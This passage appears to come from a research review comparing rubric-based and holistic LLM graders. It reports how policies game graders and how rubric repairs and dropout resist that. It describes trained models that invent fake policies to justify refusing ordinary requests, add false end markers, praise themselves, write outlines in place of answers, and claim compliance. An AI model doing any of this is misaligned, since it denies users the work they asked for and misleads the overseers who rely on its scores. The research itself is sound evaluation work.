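High agreement on AgentEval's criteria may not come from precise wording, either. On one dataset, the average correlation between scores on its four criteria was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for PReMISE's twenty. Some of that correlation probably reflects real quality, but a halo effect would also produce it, and graders may agree more easily on a general impression than on a fine point.

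Roy and colleagues also measured how consistent a single grader was. They ran it five times on each pair of responses and counted the pairs on which at least one run departed from the majority verdict. The rate was 13.9% with Auto-Rubric, 28.1% with AgentEval and 37.8% with Inverse CAI. By this measure, the noisier sources were, if anything, easier to exploit. The correlation between this rate and VFR is 0.68, though it drops to 0.27 without Auto-Rubric. Auto-Rubric has the most consistent verdicts from a single grader but the lowest agreement between graders, perhaps because each grader has its own fixed way of handling a criterion that doesn't apply.

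The two measures also come from different tasks. Alpha was computed on comparisons between ordinary responses, while VFR was computed on individual scores for manipulated ones. A rubric could make graders agree on ordinary responses but still leave them disagreeing about a manipulated one, or all fooled by it.

### Repairing a criterion

Comparisons between sources change the number of criteria, their subject, their wording and how often they apply all at once. Roy and colleagues' repairs are more informative because they edit a single rubric. For each criterion, a model receives examples of correct and incorrect scores, including successful attacks, and proposes a new wording. It can use only seven kinds of edit, and the result can't exceed 150 words.

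Several of these edits deal with manipulations from earlier sections:

- A do-not-reward clause excludes a surface feature. "Response is well-structured and organized" gains a warning not to reward bullet lists or headings that add no meaning.
- A false-positive anchor describes a known trick. "Demonstrates domain expertise" gains a note that listing terms without applying them doesn't count, which is aimed squarely at keyword insertion.
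- A maximum-score cap stops other virtues from making up for a serious fault. A criterion for factual accuracy with a scale from 1 to 5 gains a limit of 2 if the response contains any verifiably false claim.

A cap works like a small version of the veto discussed in the previous section, and it also depends on the grader recognising the false claim.

Roy and colleagues kept an edit only if it lowered VFR on development data. In the constrained version, they also rejected edits that reduced agreement on that data. They set no limit on the loss of agreement in the unconstrained version.

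| Version of the PReMISE rubric | VFR | Alpha | Pairs with an inconsistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.464 | 0.531 | 26.3% |
| Repaired, constrained | 0.360 | 0.519 | 27.4% |
| Repaired, unconstrained | 0.299 | 0.488 | 31.3% |

The constrained repairs reduced VFR by 0.104 and alpha by 0.012. Agreement fell on all four datasets, by 0.010 to 0.018, so Roy and colleagues are not quite right to call the result strictly better than the original. The drop was very small, though, and accuracy at predicting human preferences barely changed. The unconstrained repairs reduced VFR by a further 0.061 and alpha by another 0.031, so alpha fell more for the same reduction in VFR.

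The repaired rubrics average 18 criteria, compared with 20 in the originals, so part of the improvement could come from dropping weak criteria. This can't explain all of it, because even if every attack on the two dropped criteria had succeeded, removing them would have lowered the average only to about 0.40.

A bigger reservation is that the study used the same six attack strategies to select the edits and to measure the result. The attacker could read the new wording but had no new strategies. An attacker with a different strategy might do better against the repaired rubric than the reported figures indicate. Roy and colleagues describe VFR as a lower bound, because a stronger attacker could find exploits that theirs missed.

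The small loss of agreement makes sense. Any grader can see whether a response has headings, but deciding whether they add meaning takes judgement, and graders will differ over some cases. The edit replaces a question that is easy to answer but also easy to game with a harder one that is closer to what the author wanted. To that extent, there is a mild trade-off within a single rubric.

The repairs are also evidence against the idea that specificity itself helps attackers, because a repaired criterion is usually longer and more specific than the original. For example, one kind of edit replaces "Shows good reasoning ability" with a requirement to identify assumptions, derive intermediate steps and reach conclusions that follow from the premises. Roy and colleagues likewise write that refinement, not abstraction, closes the loophole. An attacker learns what to fake from "cite evidence", but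 if the criterion says that a citation counts only if the response discusses what the source found, the attacker learns that the usual fake won't work.

### Attacking the whole rubric

In practice, an attacker faces a whole rubric, and an answer that exploits one criterion may fail the others. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked complete rubrics in *Many Voices, One Reward* and compared two ways of generating a rubric for a question. In the single-voice version, a model writes the criteria as one general evaluator. In the multi-voice version, it writes separate lists as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, and the lists are pooled.

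Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, wrote both kinds of rubric for 400 questions. GPT-4o then read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to earn a yes on every criterion but be poor in every respect the rubric didn't test. GPT-4o then rated the overall quality of the answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubrics. A low rating counts against the rubric, because it suggests that a poor answer could pass.

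Fu and colleagues report that answers written for the single-voice rubrics could score well while remaining poor, and argue that a rubric covering more aspects of quality is harder to exploit. Roy and colleagues found that more detailed criteria were easier to exploit than AgentEval's. Both can be true, though they seem to conflict, because a criterion that is easy to exploit on its own can still make the whole rubric harder to exploit by adding a requirement that the same answer must satisfy.

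If attacks on separate criteria succeeded independently at the VFRs above, an answer would fool the grader on all four of AgentEval's criteria about 1.2% of the time and on all twenty of PReMISE's practically never. The grader would still be easier to fool on PReMISE's average criterion. An attacker who needs full marks should therefore prefer the short rubric, while one who only wants a higher score might prefer the long one. Real attacks aren't independent, since one invented study could impress the grader on several criteria at once.

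The experiment's effect size is hard to interpret because Fu and colleagues don't describe checking whether the answers passed their rubrics. If GPT-4o wrote a poor answer that failed a criterion, that answer would count against the rubric even though a grader applying the rubric correctly would have rejected it.

The instructions also favour longer rubrics. GPT-4o may spoil only what the rubric doesn't test, so each extra criterion rules out something it could spoil. Five roles with three to seven criteria each produce 15 to 35 criteria before exact duplicates are removed, whereas the two single-voice rubrics that Fu and colleagues print have nine and six. In their accuracy tests, they controlled for length by generating the single-voice rubric five times and pooling the results. The pooled version reached 45.1% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer comparisons, and the multi-voice one reached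 55.1%, so variety helped beyond length alone. They did not control for length in the attack.

Their own example shows that it can be unclear whether an answer passes. The question asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. The single-voice rubric requires a list of all the companies, but the answer that supposedly passes is a brief overview that starts with Apple and Amazon. The exchange lists thousands of companies, so a strict grader would fail this answer on the first criterion. The example illustrates a lenient grader at least as much as a gap in the rubric.

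Under the multi-voice rubric, an answer should admit that the task is impractical and offer a method instead of a full list. The passing answer describes a better one that would define a scope, select some firms and analyse each from its filings, but it analyses none of them itself. It closely resembles the outlines that earned full marks in Wang and colleagues' training run. It is more honest than the overview about what is feasible, but a user who wanted to learn about these companies would learn more from the overview.

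### The attack nobody has run

Neither study attacked a rubric-free grader. Fu and colleagues used a holistic rating as the standard for comparison, and they did not instruct GPT-4o to fool it. The ratings would also have been a poor measure of robustness, because the same model wrote and rated the answers. AgentEval's "helpfulness" comes close to a holistic standard, but it is a written criterion with a definition, and the attacker read it.

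VFRs for single criteria also can't be compared directly with a success rate against a holistic grade, because an attack on one criterion changes only part of the score. With equal weights, taking one criterion from no credit to full credit raises a PReMISE score by 5% of the scale and an AgentEval score by 25%. Multiplying these increases by the VFRs gives an expected gain per attack of about 2% of the scale for PReMISE and 8% for AgentEval. A successful attack on a holistic grade moves the whole grade, so it could succeed far less often and do the same damage. But a single response can attack many criteria at once, and Roy and colleagues didn't measure how well that works.

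The paired comparison by Li and colleagues remains the closest substitute, and it suggests that anything that tells the grader what to look for may become a target, including the correct answer. In a parallel test, they gave the graders a reference answer instead of a rubric. On ordinary samples, the reference made the three general-purpose graders 2.7 to 4.7 points more accurate. On attacked samples, it made them 0.2 to 1.7 points less accurate, much as the rubric did.

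In the rubric test, however, the attack targeted only the rubric, so accuracy should fall less without one, whichever format is easier to fool. A fair test would add responses written to impress a grader that gives one overall score, and show both sets to both kinds of grader. A generic attack on each grader would separate the effect of the attacker reading the grading standard from the effect of a polished bad answer. Repeating the tailored attacks with the standard hidden from the attacker would measure how much secrecy helps. People would have to decide what each response deserved.

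## What models learn when trained against each grader

A fixed set of manipulated responses tests a grader only against tricks that a researcher thought of. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model in training) finds its own tricks without seeing the rubric or being told to cheat, because training makes whatever raises the score more likely. It also gets many tries. In one study below, runs lasted up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so the grader scored at least 1.2 million answers in a full run. A trick that appears once in 10,000 answers would probably be missing from a test set of 500, but it would appear about 120 times in such a run even if training never made it more common.

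A grader may be exploitable even if a policy trained against it shows no gaming, because the policy may never have found a trick that works. Training scores can also rise without the answers improving, so each study needs a second measure that the policy hasn't trained against.

### One rating or a weighted sum

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with several kinds of reward, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In explicit aggregation, a formula combines the grader's verdicts on the criteria, with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees these labels instead of the weights and gives one overall rating.

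Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat the rubric-free rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Explicit aggregation also beat the untrained model, but Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights can be brittle.

Faulty rubric wording may also have hurt explicit aggregation's results. The formula rewards an answer for meeting a pitfall criterion, which works only if the criterion describes something good, such as avoiding misinformation. But the instructions for writing medical rubrics call for pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one example is "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A grader that reads this literally marks it as met when the answer omits the risks, and the formula then rewards the omission. A grader giving one overall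 rating can infer that the omission should count against the answer. Pitfalls make up 13–15% of the criteria, so part of the gap between the two methods could come from the wording of the rubrics.

A smaller experiment used HealthBench conversations for both training and testing. In each row of the table, the grader gave one overall rating.

| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | Trained model's HealthBench score |
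|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the lowest and highest scores. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the grader more information, whether or not that information is a set of criteria. The differences among the best rubrics are too small to interpret, because what appears to be the same setting as the last row scored 37.2% in another table in the paper.

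Gunjal and colleagues did not test for gaming. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and final answers, so a trick that earned undeserved scores during training would look like an improvement in the final results. This could matter a lot because Mahmoud and colleagues found high exploitation rates with the same grader. The GPQA gain is more reliable evidence, since each question has one correct option, but it doesn't show whether open-ended answers improved.

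Gunjal and colleagues tested whether graders could recognise 3,027 medical answers that another model had deliberately made worse. Graders of every size preferred the original more often when they had the rubric. However, the altered answers were not designed to earn a high score.

Rubrics also helped when other models graded the training answers. The gain over a rubric-free rating was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader, 0.1 with a 14-billion one and 0.8 with a 32-billion one. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across graders, but the trained models' scores spanned 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, only a slight difference.

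### A checklist or one overall score

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 130,000 user requests, the larger model looked at answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail. It then scored two new answers 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100. Where a program could check an item exactly, the program's result counted for half of that item's score.

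The smaller model learned offline, through direct preference optimisation, to prefer the better of two stored answers. One alternative reward used the same 72-billion-parameter grader, also with 25 scores per answer, and a nearly identical prompt without the checklist. Another used Skywork, a reward model, which is a network trained on people's preferences to output a score.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | One overall score | Skywork reward model | Checklist |
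|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (prompts fully followed, lenient check) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (constraints met) | 82.6 | 81.5 | 79.4 | 84.4 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (length-adjusted win rate) | 36.2 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

The model trained on checklist scores beat the one trained on overall scores on all five benchmarks, by 2.9 to 8.0 points. Training on overall scores left the model slightly worse than before on these measures. One likely reason is that the grader gave too many perfect overall scores. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several scripts. Its checklist scores for the two answers were 95.2 and 0.

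IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench all count how many explicit requirements an answer meets, which favours a reward that does the same. On the two more general benchmarks, the Skywork reward model did better than the checklist. The checklist method also used programs, but they explain only part of its advantage. On FollowBench's stricter measure, which requires an answer to meet every constraint, the model scored 75.3 with the full checklist method, 73.8 without the programs and 70.3 with one overall score. Scoring every item 25 times also gives the checklist many more judgements to average.

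In early trials, models sometimes gamed the grader by writing a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, much like the outlines in Wang and colleagues' later training run. To counter this, Viswanathan and colleagues added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist for whether the answer addresses the request directly, stays on topic and suits the context. This criterion is in effect a small holistic judgement within the checklist. The researchers did not report a systematic test of whether it stopped the gaming.

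Offline training is also a weaker test than reinforcement learning against a live grader. The untrained model wrote all the stored answers, so the policy could not try new tricks during training and have the grader score them.

### What holistic graders taught

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested holistic grading with live graders. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller graders gave the score directly, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller graders and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results. The grading prompt had general rules about accuracy and helpfulness, and a rule against answers designed to win a high score.

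Every policy trained with a direct grader ended up gaming it. The policy's training score approached the maximum of 9 while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger graders only delayed the fall, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model didn't prevent it.

Models trained with the reasoning graders seemed to do much better. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. When Liu and colleagues read the answers from one of these models, a Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to refuse. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it wrote that a platform policy forbade essays and added a false marker for the end of the response. It then praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. gpt-oss-120b treated the policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. The Llama model used this strategy consistently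 in the 100 answers they read, and several changes to the grading prompt failed to stop it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers in the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The trained Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a grader that compared two answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It invented requirements in its answers and met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the other answer. Policies that started from Qwen models did worse on this benchmark. Since OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the result also doesn't show that the trick would work on other companies' graders.

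These answers combine several manipulations. The self-praise resembles the claims of compliance that Wang and colleagues found under a criterion-by-criterion grader, and the invented policy is false content stated confidently. The false end marker is closer to an instruction planted for the grader, which this comparison doesn't cover. Nobody tested how much each manipulation contributed.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted how gpt-oss-120b would rate the policies trained against it. The largest direct grader agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than a reasoning grader less than a third its size (an alpha of 0.88 compared with 0.86), yet only the smaller one produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The reasoning graders had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained them without the written reasoning,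 gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting policies lower scores. A plausible explanation is that graders trained on the reasoning also learned gpt-oss-120b's mistakes, so gpt-oss-120b overrated the same answers they did.

Liu and colleagues also gave the largest direct grader a rubric for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised the grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers from 0.42 to 0.61 before fine-tuning and from 0.88 to 0.90 after it, but policies trained against the grader still learned to game it. The grader still gave a single score, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate verdicts on each criterion would have helped.

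A rubric might well have caught the refusal, because an answer that names no habits fails the criterion "Names habits that should change", whatever policy it cites. But the claims of compliance also got past a criterion-by-criterion grader.

### Planting a weakness on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which errors the policy will find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that plants a known one. One grader scores the answer against a rubric, and another checks for a particular habit, such as self-praise. If it finds the habit, the answer gets a bonus of 0.5:

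training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the habit is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks), with four habits planted one at a time. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were reassuring closings on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers attribute both to the fact that these habits are rare in answers to such prompts.

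The researchers tracked two signals to decide when gaming began: the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and how often the habit appeared among the highest-scoring answers. They counted gaming as starting at the first step where both smoothed signals passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The average gap equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so its thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16–24% of answers.

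| Planted preference | Prompts | Gaming began at step | Range over the 12 thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closings | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular closing phrases | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| A three-part layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
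| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad ones. Within each set of prompts, the habit started later in runs with a lower ratio. A habit that already accompanies good answers spreads as the policy learns to write them, whereas self-praise is held back at first by its association with bad ones. With only three runs per set of prompts, this pattern is plausible but not firmly established.

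The self-praise run began gaming much later than two other runs, but it ended with the lowest HealthBench score. Training without a planted bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The self-praise run lowered it to 36.1, and the two runs that began gaming earlier ended at 43.2 and 44.4.

The researchers also built a language-model agent to detect from training logs when gaming began. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the size of the bonus or the separate rubric score. It compared early and late answers, and its estimates were within 20 steps of the reference on average. In the run that rewarded particular words on VerInstruct, it detected the policy's repeated use of "empower". Simpler monitors that judged each sampled step on its own missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

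CHERRL shows how quickly a policy finds a weakness in the grader, but not which grading format has more weaknesses. The bonus doesn't depend on the rubric, so the researchers could have added it to a holistic score in the same way. A bonus worth half of the rubric's range is also larger than many real biases. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, though, the policy still took longer to discover habits with lower odds ratios.

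### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) exclude a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues behind RubricArmor.) The grader still judges every criterion in one call, and the training code then drops some of the verdicts but always keeps at least three.

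The grader must apply the same criteria to all 16 answers to a question. Otherwise, one answer about the seasons might earn points for mentioning the tilt while another loses points for omitting the hemispheres, and the difference in their scores would come from which criteria were drawn rather than from the answers.

Suppose two answers each beat the average for their question by ten points. One gains all ten points on a single criterion, while the other gains one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by five points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 5 points for the first and about 1.6 for the second. The reward for an improvement on one criterion is therefore less reliable, which should slow the policy's learning of single-criterion tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven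 mechanism.

Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak.

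The next table gives the average scores from the stronger grader over steps 400–600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

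Dropout helped in most cases, and more in science than in medicine. With half of the criteria hidden, the average gap between the two graders for the 8-billion-parameter model shrank from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science, but only from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine. Scores on the training rubrics stayed about the same, so dropout didn't work simply by slowing training. Hiding 60% of the criteria in the medical run gave a slightly worse result than hiding none.

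Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, with half of the criteria hidden, the 8-billion-parameter model still lost 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so anyone who checked regularly with a stronger grader could do about as well by stopping early. In medicine, the peak without dropout was higher than the late average with it. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

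Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick while another is hidden. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and hid each group together, which improved the results at every model size.

Dropout should be least effective against a trick that earns credit on every criterion. If an answer claims to meet the whole rubric and the grader accepts the claim, the answer gets full marks whichever criteria are kept. Yang and colleagues did not test such claims separately.

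### Format, grader strength and rubric quality

None of these studies isolates the effect of the grading format on gaming. Gunjal and colleagues came closest to isolating the format, because explicit and implicit aggregation used the same grader and rubrics. But the two methods also weighted the criteria differently, and no independent grader checked the open-ended answers. Liu and colleagues had a separate grader, but they varied only whether the training grader saw a rubric, and it gave one overall score either way.

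The other factors can also have large effects. In Liu and colleagues' study, teaching a grader to imitate the stronger grader's reasoning changed the policy's behaviour far more visibly than adding a rubric did. Rubric quality matters too. When Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, the policies trained with those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench. All beat the 23.9% from rubric-free training, but HealthBench itself uses a rubric, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison, the preference between trained and untrained models reversed once the graders no longer saw the rubric.

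A direct test would train the same model against the same grader in three ways: without a rubric, with a rubric and one overall score, and with a rubric and separate verdicts. Each version would need several runs, and people would have to read some of the answers. A small sample could reveal a crude trick. Liu and colleagues discovered the invented policies by reading 100 answers, after more than a thousand training steps in which the scores had only improved.
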